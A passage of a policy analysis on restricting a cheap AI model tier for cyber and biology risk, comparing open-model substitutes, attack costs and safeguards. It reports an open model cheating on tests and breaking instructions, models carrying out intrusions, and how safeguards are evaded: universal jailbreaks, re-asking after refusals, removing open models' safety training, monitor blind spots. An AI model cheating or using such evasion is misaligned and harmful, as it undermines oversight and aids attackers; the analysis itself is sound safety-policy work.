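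The lag in hacking is similar or slightly longer. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tested Sol, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released the weights in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June.

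Luna performed near the level of GPT-5.4 on the ExploitGym hacking test. GPT-5.4 came out in early March, so on the day of its preview Luna was nearly four months behind the closed frontier, about where a good open model would be. This is likely to recur, because cheap tiers and open models both reproduce a flagship's abilities some months later. By the time a developer can sell an ability cheaply, someone else may be about to release an open model that has it.

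GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released shortly before Luna's preview, was the best free model for hacking in June. AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to two closed models from February, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, also found its cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6.

| Alternative during the June gate | Available since | Hacking ability compared with Luna | Who could monitor its use |
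|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Higher on capture-the-flag challenges | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | About equal on ExploitGym, lower on capture-the-flag challenges | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Probably slightly lower on short tasks | Nobody, on a private copy |

The last comparison is rough because it doesn't test GLM-5.2 against Luna directly. It relies on GLM-5.2 having performed similarly to GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's tasks, and on GPT-5.3-Codex having been released a month before GPT-5.4. Even so, an attacker who couldn't get Luna in June could download a model nearly as capable, or pay five times as much for GPT-5.5, which was better at hacking and already on general sale. On ability alone, v was probably close to 1, and the restriction mainly denied attackers Luna's lower price.

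### The foreign-availability test

US export law has long had a test for whether foreign supply undermines a restriction. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a company could ask the Commerce Department to find that buyers in a restricted country could already get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States. The product had to be actually available, and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If the company offered reasonable evidence, officials needed reliable evidence to reject the claim.

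A positive finding normally ended the control. The president could keep it in place for national security, but then had to negotiate with other governments to cut off the foreign supply. If the talks failed within six months, or eighteen with an extension, the licence requirement lapsed.

In July 1989 the Commerce Department used the test to free ordinary desktop computers for sale to the Soviet bloc, over the objections of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Much more powerful computers stayed under control, because only the cheaper desktops had foreign equivalents. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced the older law, still calls for a process that lets licence applicants request an assessment of foreign availability, but it drops the fixed deadlines.

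Luna would do well under this test. GLM-5.2 comes from China, and anyone can download it and copy it without limit, so only its quality is open to dispute. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models under the June export order, the result depends on the date. In June, Mythos 5 had no known open equivalent from abroad, since CAISI's full assessment called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed US models. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was an equivalent. Officials would have needed a new reason to keep such a control after that.

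The test does not fit this case perfectly. It leaves out American alternatives such as GPT-5.5 because the government could control those too, but anyone judging whether the Luna gate reduced harm has to count them. It also rests on the assumption that a control is useless once the product is available abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The customer list for a hosted American model is unlikely to be one of them.

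### What attackers use in practice

The availability of free models doesn't prove that attackers use them. Attackers might prefer closed models even when free ones are nearly as good, in which case w is lower than we would estimate from the lag figures.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers run agentic frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Security professionals built these frameworks to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Attackers combine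 the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who presumably sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

None of the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers exploit was new. The frameworks helped attackers because they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. For now, they are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous network activity. AI has increased the number of attempts, mostly against organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

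Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, similarly described dozens of groups that hand decisions over to AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Some use older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder only named the target and asked the model for a way in. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries.

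Developers' reports show that attackers use closed models too. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, cites a Chinese-backed group that had Anthropic's Claude carry out 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in at four to six key points. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in its summary of Anthropic's threat report that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

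Both kinds of evidence are incomplete, because the NCSC hears about attacks that victims notice, which overrepresents conspicuous ones, and developers see only their own customers. Together they show that attackers use whatever tools are available. Neither shows that attackers particularly favour the cheap tiers of closed model families. Open models appeared in many of the incidents, which suggests that losing access to Luna would not have stopped many of these attackers.

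### Saxe's case against restriction

Security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader case against restrictions in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), while the June gate was still in place. Saxe argues that because attackers and defenders can use the same models, what matters is which side adopts them faster. In his account, defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the software under attack. They also have a strong motive to adopt new tools because they are already losing. Skilled attackers gain less, because they can break into almost any organisation with traditional methods.

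Attackers also have open models only a few months behind the frontier, which they can adapt by removing the safety training and training them further for attacks. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. A restriction on closed models therefore mainly affects defenders. Saxe wants these models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

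The events of the autumn supported Saxe's account of the attackers' tools, since the NCSC and CrowdStrike both found attackers using open models on familiar weaknesses. Other parts of Saxe's argument now look weaker. Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling", and as late as 3 November, according to Martin, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, also disputes the idea that defenders will benefit more than attackers, at least for now. He argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital, for example, has to test an automated defence before trusting it with live systems, whereas a criminal can simply try again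 if an attack fails.

If Chismon is right, wide release helps attackers more than Saxe expects. But restricting Luna still might not help defenders, because attackers would still have GLM-5.2.

### Monitoring, delay and the quality of substitutes

A developer can watch how people use a closed model, ban those who misuse it and repair its filters as new tricks appear. It can no longer do this with an open model once the weights are public. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI had similar experiences with other open models. For example, when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers asked again.

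This is a good argument for filters and monitoring on Luna, which Saxe also supports, but not for a gate, which could increase harm. Suppose ten criminals use Luna and OpenAI stops four of them before they do any harm. If a gate sends all ten to an equally capable open model where nobody stops those four, the number of successful criminals rises from six to ten, so v is 1.67.

A better argument for restricting access is that it delays attackers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say that this gave defenders a head start before attackers could get models with similar abilities, and that GLM-5.3 is now such a model. By Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by six to seven months. It came out only four months after Mythos Preview, so it is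 probably still somewhat weaker, and the head start may have been longer than Anthropic claims.

A head start is useful only if the repairs reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model used the fixes to work out the original flaws and build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker read the files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. Governments have started to demand faster repairs. A US directive of 10 June gives federal agencies three days to patch the highest-risk flaws (Sophos, 2026).

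Delay is a weak argument for restricting Luna. A restriction gives defenders time only until attackers have an equivalent model, and GPT-5.5 had already been on sale for two months when Luna's preview began. The argument is stronger for Sol, because it was more capable than any model OpenAI then had on general sale, and an open equivalent was probably several months away.

The quality of substitutes also strengthens the case for restricting Sol more than the case for restricting Luna, because open models do worst on long attacks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where it stalled around step 11 of a 32-step attack. Sol usually completed an attack of that length. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model lacked hacking skill or lost track of the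 task. However, Lawfare reported a similar pattern for an earlier Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, which was competitive on structured tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

Open models can also be unreliable. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in other exercises. An intruder who needs to stay hidden for weeks would have reason to avoid such a model, and would also have little use for Luna, which is weak at long tasks.

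### Cost per successful attack

The argument that bears most directly on a cheap tier is that a low price is dangerous in itself, because it buys more attempts. The figure that matters is

cost per success = price of an attempt ÷ chance of success

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Price of an attempt | Success on a weak target | Cost per success | Success on a hardened target | Cost per success |
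|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | $10 | 50% | $20 | 5% | $200 |
| Small model | $1 | 20% | $5 | 0% | No success at any price |

The small model is more dangerous than the flagship against weak targets, because an attacker with $1,000 can expect 200 successes from the small model and 50 from the flagship. The small model's price doesn't matter for tasks it never completes.

The length of an attack largely determines which case applies. Suppose the flagship gets each step right 90% of the time and the small model 60%, and any mistake means starting over. An attempt still costs $10 with the flagship and $1 with the small model.

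| Steps in the attack | Flagship: success, cost per success | Small model: success, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, $11 | 60%, $1.67 |
| 5 | 59%, $17 | 7.8%, $13 |
| 10 | 35%, $29 | 0.6%, $165 |

The small model is cheaper for attacks of up to five steps. For longer attacks it costs more, and the gap grows quickly with length. An attacker who can save progress and repeat only the failed step would do much better with the small model. But each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack, and hardened networks are more likely to have someone watching.

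All this makes a cheap tier more dangerous than one would expect from its test scores, but an attacker who loses access to it can switch to another cheap model. Suppose a freely available model also succeeds 20% of the time against weak targets and costs $2 an attempt to run. Each success then costs $10, so restricting the small model doubles the attacker's cost per success from $5. If the attacker has a fixed computing budget, this halves the number of successful attacks, and v is 0.5 even though the two models are equally able. But if attackers can spend more and each victim is worth $5,000 to them, hardly any will give up over an extra $5, and v stays near 1.

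The evidence favours the second case. Johnson writes that as AI tools get cheaper, attackers face no meaningful financial constraint when they choose targets. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers could therefore already attempt easy tasks cheaply. The $1,000 cost of each Firefox attack is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because the attacker pays once and can use the result on every visitor to a website until the patch arrives.

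### Which threats give reason to restrict a cheap tier

A cheap model helps attackers most in mass attacks on weak targets. These attacks are frequent, and the NCSC's account of the autumn shows AI making them more frequent. Substitutes also work best here, because the tasks are short, the flaws are known and free models handle them well. H may therefore be large, but 1 − s is small. That justifies filters and monitoring that burden lawful users little. Stricter measures would need unusual evidence, such as evidence that a cheap tier is well ahead of every free model in cost per success.

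Attacks on hardened systems give the least reason to restrict a cheap tier. They could do far more damage, but a model like Luna rarely completes them, so blocking it prevents few attacks and the restriction belongs on the flagship. This will change as cheap models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking range, which had no planted flaw. If free models continue to lag by four to seven months, one could do the same by the summer of 2027, at about the time cheap closed tiers catch up.

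Biology is the hardest case to estimate. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers and government testers now treat AI-enabled biological terrorism as a credible concern. A low price adds little to this danger, because someone making a pathogen needs only a modest number of good answers and spends far more on the laboratory than on the model. Easy access probably adds more, because a novice who would never set up an open model could use ChatGPT, where Luna is the default for free users. So w may be lower here than among professional criminals.

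People can still switch to another model, which limits how much harm a restriction can prevent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and estimated that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. AISI cautions that its hacking measurements cannot be extended to other fields, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

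In the earlier example of a $10 trillion attack, H was $100 million at a yearly probability of one in 100,000. A filter that blocks half the misuse prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, even if nine tenths of what it blocks continues elsewhere. At a probability of one in 10 million, it prevents $50,000. A filter on a narrow set of questions that few lawful users ask could be worth having across much of that range. Restricting access to the whole model would be justified only at the higher probability, or if much less of the blocked misuse continued elsewhere. The case for restricting a cheap tier is therefore strongest in biology, provided that the restriction covers only the dangerous questions.

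## Checking whether a milder measure would do

A restriction is unnecessary if a less intrusive measure would have prevented about as much harm. Developers have at least seven options, from mild to severe: monitoring accounts, blocking specific tasks, sending risky requests to a weaker model, removing dangerous material from the training data, checking users' identities, releasing the model in stages, and withholding it. The order is approximate because a filter that blocks most of biology may burden more people than an identity check for a few tasks.

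*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, separates changes to the model itself from controls on its deployment. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the deployment controls. Luna is closed, so OpenAI can use all seven measures on it.

### Monitoring accounts

With account monitoring, a company restricts only the few users whose behaviour looks dangerous. As GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes it, a user whose requests keep triggering a filter might get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. OpenAI similarly sends GPT-5.6 accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then block more of the user's requests, suggest applying for trusted access, or close the account. A business that resells the model can label each of its customers, so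 that one customer's abuse doesn't lead to the others losing access.

Monitoring works best against misuse that takes many requests. It does little against someone who needs a single answer, and a banned user can open another account. Well-organised users can also get a lot out of a model despite monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company used request metadata to link specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek to accounts that were copying Claude's abilities. A similar operation by Moonshot, another Chinese developer, involved over 3.4 million exchanges.

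### Blocking specific tasks

All three GPT-5.6 tiers have the same two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first flags any message about hacking or about dangerous biology and chemistry. A second model, trained to reason about safety rules, then decides what kind of threat the flagged answer poses, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For ordinary users, the monitor also blocks some work with legitimate uses, such as large automated searches for software flaws or help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus.

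Sol and Terra also have classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, and it did not train them for Luna.

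The reason for Luna's lighter safeguards must be that it can do less harm when they fail, since the three tiers behave about equally well. Without any outside monitor, Luna gave safe responses to 98.6% of cybersecurity test prompts drawn from real use, and Sol to 98.1%. On the most severe biology prompts, the figures were 94.6% and 94.3%. OpenAI gives the same reason in general terms, writing that it matched the safeguards to each model's "capability profile". It kept the detailed reasoning in an internal report, partly because some of it could help attackers.

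OpenAI's practice therefore shows that models with the same designation can have different safeguards. In August, OpenAI gave the updated Luna the same safeguards as in July and made it the default for free users that day. If OpenAI was right that Luna could safely go to millions of people with one fewer layer of safeguards than Sol, it is hard to see why Luna needed the same restriction as Sol in June.

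### What recall shows

OpenAI tested its monitor on a set of deliberately hard cases and reported the recall, which is the share of harmful cases that the system flags:

recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases

| Stage | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the user's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking the model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Whole system | 94.8% | 80.6% |

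The monitor missed about one biology case in 19 and one cyber case in five. OpenAI built the test set from borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations in real traffic, cases that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not yet seen. The miss rates therefore don't estimate how much misuse gets through in practice. The monitor probably does better against a careless criminal who asks for malware outright, and worse against a skilled attacker who studies its weaknesses.

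Recall also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the monitor blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. It doesn't measure how serious the missed cases were either. Missing ten requests for a simple phishing email matters less than missing one for a working attack on a bank. OpenAI published one set of figures for the whole family, so Luna's own recall is unknown. It could be lower than the published figures if the test included the extra classifiers on Sol and Terra.

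The table gives a clue to how much the layers add. If a flag from either check counted as a catch and the two checks made their mistakes independently, the whole system would catch 98.7% of biology cases and 94.9% of cyber cases. It caught fewer in both areas, and the shortfall was much larger in cybersecurity. There, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one point, because the two checks mostly miss the same cases. A developer that adds a third layer should therefore measure what it catches that the others miss, rather than assume that it makes the system much safer.

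Blocking and account monitoring work better together than either does alone. Suppose an attacker needs five useful answers, each request has a 19.4% chance of passing the monitor, and the attempts are independent. Without bans, the attacker needs about 26 requests. If the developer closes each account at its third flagged request, an attacker who is collecting advice needs about seven accounts, because the advice can be carried from one account to the next. An attack that has to run from start to finish in one account succeeds with only about 0.4% of accounts, so the attacker needs roughly 250.

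That protection disappears if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on many different tasks. If each request passes 90% of the time, a single account is enough in 97% of cases. OpenAI therefore focused on universal jailbreaks and used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for them automatically. With the best attack from that search and blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% using the attack. After OpenAI made repairs it solved none, though this result applies only to that attack.

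AISI still found broad ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of its testing. Evidence like this strengthens the case for a severe measure such as restricting access, because safeguards that attackers can get around are no real alternative. But the strength of that argument depends on what an attacker gains by breaking them. Breaking Sol's safeguards gives an attacker the most capable hacking model that OpenAI had on sale in July, while breaking Luna's gives roughly the hacking ability of GPT-5.4, which had been on sale since March.

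### Answering with a weaker model

A developer can send a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request, the system passes it to Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. The user still gets an answer, but an attacker gets only the help Opus 5 can give. Anthropic also reroutes requests to build exploits, malware or other attack tools, to keep Mythos-level cyber abilities out of reach.

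Anthropic launched Fable with a deliberately crude classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so that people could use the model for everything else while the company worked on a more precise filter. It wrote that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a classifier that, in its tests, cut the number of biology questions rerouted to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms or laboratory results, while Opus 5 still handles virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests, but the announcement gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower filter also lets more misuse through.

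Fortune (2026) reported that users see a notice when Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards apply, but that another safeguard made the model less effective on some AI-development requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden limit gives an attacker less to learn from, but a lawful user who doesn't know about it can't rephrase the question, switch models or complain. It is therefore considerably less proportionate than a visible limit of the same size.

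Rerouting suits a flagship model better than a cheap one, because the requests must go to a model below the capability threshold. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry blocked prompts on less capable models. Luna would be a doubtful choice for receiving them, since OpenAI designated it High in the same two domains as Sol. To reroute requests from Luna, OpenAI would have to keep running an older or smaller model that is weak enough to be safe but good enough to be useful.

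### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data to try to stop a model from acquiring dangerous abilities, whereas filters leave those abilities intact. Removing the data is more severe in one respect, because the developer can't restore a missing skill for a vetted user without further training. But it still works after the developer publishes the weights.

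Moonshot tried a milder measure with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model of about 3 trillion parameters announced in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept ordinary programming. Its stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

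To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
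| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but would make little difference to an attacker. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt fell from about 54% to 43%, which raises the cost per success by 28%. According to the scores in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and attackers could turn to a rival open model that scored higher. AISI's December finding that K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks also suggests that the cuts left most of the danger in place.

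The experiment is still valuable, because few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. It also bears on whether a developer can separate attacking skills from ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so it was still very good at programming after the cuts. But the published comparison covers only exploitation, and without a programming score for the uncut version, it's unclear how much useful skill the cuts removed.

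Researchers disagree about how much this method can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to emerging research in which carefully choosing training data built strong safeguards into models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses the difficulties, including cost, filtering errors, lower-quality data and the many languages used on the internet. Moonshot's result fits the earlier point that removal works better on particular facts than on a general skill. Removal could therefore be more effective in biology, where a novice depends on specific techniques.

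OpenAI could have applied the measure to Luna only before training. It would have needed a separate dataset for its cheapest tier and, if it trained on Sol's answers, would have had to filter those too.

### Checking who the user is

Trusted access relaxes blocking for people who can show a legitimate reason to do a risky task. OpenAI runs two such programmes for GPT-5.6, and both keep the monitoring and still block the most dangerous requests.

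Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and reviews its plans. Approved laboratories can then get help with work, such as developing treatments, that could also serve a weapons maker. Trusted Access for Cyber covers tasks such as confirming reported flaws, analysing malware and testing patches. It is open to individuals who verify their identity as well as to organisations. A security researcher working alone can therefore apply, but a biologist without an institution has no equivalent route.

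In August, OpenAI split the cyber programme, now part of a larger scheme, Daybreak, into two levels (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). Members of Daybreak Blue use general models, including Sol, for authorised defensive work, while Daybreak Red also covers offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Both levels require identity checks, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, and since September every account has needed a hardware security key, as *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* explains. The keys make it much harder for a criminal to take over an approved account with a stolen password.

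Identity checks stop anonymous attackers and make bans last, because a banned person can't simply register again. In the earlier example, the attacker who needed seven accounts would need seven convincing identities. The checks don't prevent theft of a legitimate user's session, misuse by an approved employee, or fraud by a well-funded group that can set up a plausible company. It's hard to measure how often impostors get through, because a successful one looks like any other customer. A developer could find out by hiring testers to apply under false identities.

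Trusted access is a mild measure if users need approval for only a few tasks. Someone who uses Luna to summarise email will never need to apply, and a hospital's security team can get approval for work the filter would otherwise block. Trusted access becomes severe when users need approval to use the model at all. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security field. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce support, but it probably favours large firms over a small company that only wants to protect itself. If small companies can't get access, the programme does little to reduce the burden of the blocks.

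### Releasing in stages and withholding

In a staged release, a few users get the model first while the developer looks for problems. This prevents misuse by everyone still waiting, but the benefit outlasts the stage only if the developer uses the time to fix something. Staged release is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

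The work on GPT-5.6's safeguards gives some support to the June preview. Four private testing organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before the general release. But OpenAI could have made those repairs with Luna already on sale, blocking nearly all requests about hacking and advanced biology at first and narrowing the filter as its tests allowed. People who wanted a cheap model for email, translation or customer service would have lost almost nothing. Anthropic had used a broad filter of this kind for biology when it launched Fable on 9 June, less than three weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview.

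On the public evidence, a broad temporary filter looks like the best milder alternative to the gate around Luna. Officials could object that a broad filter covers more topics but is no harder to trick, and they had just seen Amazon's researchers get around some of Fable's safeguards. That is a fair objection to releasing Sol early, but a weaker one for Luna, because a user who got past Luna's filter would have found little that GPT-5.5 didn't already offer.

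Withholding a model prevents all public misuse of it, though thieves and insiders may still get access. OpenAI did this in August when it delayed Astra after tests showed critical hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). How much harm withholding prevents depends on what else attackers can get. In July, the US and UK testing institutes tested the open model Kimi K3 on the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench, and it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI ranked K3 above GLM-5.2, the best free model for hacking in June. So withholding one of those closed models would have kept a real ability from attackers, which could not be said of withholding Luna.

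### Lighter duties for a model that is no more dangerous

A developer may delay a cheap tier because its assessment isn't finished. The EU's Code of Practice offers a way to shorten that work. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those that pose systemic risk, and the European Commission says these providers are few.

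Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can skip this step for a model they can demonstrate is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

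If Luna fell under these rules, OpenAI could propose Sol as the reference model. Luna's lower hacking scores would support the proposal, and outside evaluators could spend their time on the model where testing matters most. Two differences could count against Luna. Sol's safety depends partly on the activation classifiers, which Luna lacks, so OpenAI would have to show that Luna is as safe without them. Luna's low price also lets an attacker make more attempts, which a comparison of benchmark scores would miss. The provision reduces testing and paperwork without changing access, so regulators could use it to treat a cheap tier more lightly without ignoring it.

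### Choosing the mildest package that is enough

Developers usually combine these measures, so the necessity question applies to the package. The rule is to choose the mildest package that brings the remaining risk of that tier down to the accepted level. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a developer could estimate that risk. Testers first try to evade the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer then uses the result in an uplift model to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

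A simpler version reuses s, for substitution, and e, which now covers everything the package blocks, from the earlier formula. If H₀ is the yearly harm from misuse of the tier with no safeguards, the remaining marginal risk is

R = H₀ × (1 − e) × (1 − s)

and the package is enough if R is no higher than the accepted level, A.

In this invented example, A is $5 million a year, and a cheap tier without safeguards would lead to $100 million of harm (H₀). With s at 0.8, $20 million of that counts against the tier. Account monitoring that blocks half of the $20 million leaves $10 million, which is still above A. Adding task blocking raises the share blocked to 80% and leaves $4 million, so the developer needs no further restrictions. For a flagship that could carry the same designation, with H₀ at $1 billion and s at 0.3, $700 million counts and the same package leaves $140 million. The developer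 would need to block more than 99% of the $700 million, which may well require trusted access and a delay.

In the example, if testers find a jailbreak that halves the share of harm the cheap tier's package blocks, from 80% to 40%, the remaining risk rises to $12 million, and the developer has to repair the filter or take the next step. The baseline matters just as much. If a regulator ignores substitution, setting s to zero, the cheap tier's package has to block 95% of the harm instead of 75%.

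Nobody has published an accepted level in dollars for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's standard requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm without giving a number. Even a rough level would make the choice of measure easier to check. Anyone who adopts a stricter measure should name the result that ruled out the milder one, so that everyone knows what would allow a return to it.

| Measure | Evidence that the package can stop here |
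|---|---|
| Account monitoring | Harmful use takes many requests, and the developer usually catches it in time |
| Blocking specific tasks | Recall is high for this tier, and outside testers need great effort to find a universal jailbreak |
| Routing to a weaker model | The weaker model is below the capability threshold and gives attackers little useful help |
| Removing training data | A comparison with an uncut version shows a large loss of dangerous skill and a small loss of useful skill |
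| Identity checks and trusted access | Testers with false identities rarely get in, and legitimate small users usually do |
| Staged release | The delay has a fixed end, and the developer is repairing a named weakness that a broad filter cannot cover |
| Withholding | Every milder package leaves too much risk, and attackers have no equivalent model |

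## Counting what the restriction costs

A restriction can be the mildest one that works and still cost lawful users more than it prevents. That cost is C in the formula for weighing a restriction, and an analyst can estimate it for each model tier as

C = U × f × g

U is the number of lawful users, f is the number of tasks per user that the restriction affects each year, and g is the average loss per affected task. The loss is the value the user would have got from the restricted model, minus the value of the best option still available, plus the trouble of switching.

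Suppose a strict filter on a flagship model affects 100,000 users ten times a year and costs them $20 each time. The total cost is $20 million a year. If a filter on the cheapest tier affects 50 million users twice a year and costs them 30 cents each time, the total is $30 million. Each user in the second group loses only 60 cents a year, which is too little to complain about, so a regulator who waits for complaints will miss the larger cost.

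Prices are a poor guide to g. A firm that pays a cent for a summary may save ten minutes of someone's time, and a free user pays nothing. Revenue therefore understates C, especially for the cheapest tier.

### Who uses the cheap tiers

About 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI, and Luna has been the default model on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan since August. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer have access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna is still better than the model it replaced. Both statements are true, but the first matters more for C, because a free user who loses Luna would have to pay to use Sol.

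The best figures for businesses come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Its Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* gives the share of each developer's sales that came from its flagship model around July 2026. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and counts a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of that week's best model.

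| Measure | Top models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tokens bought through Ramp | 25% (Sol) | 75% |
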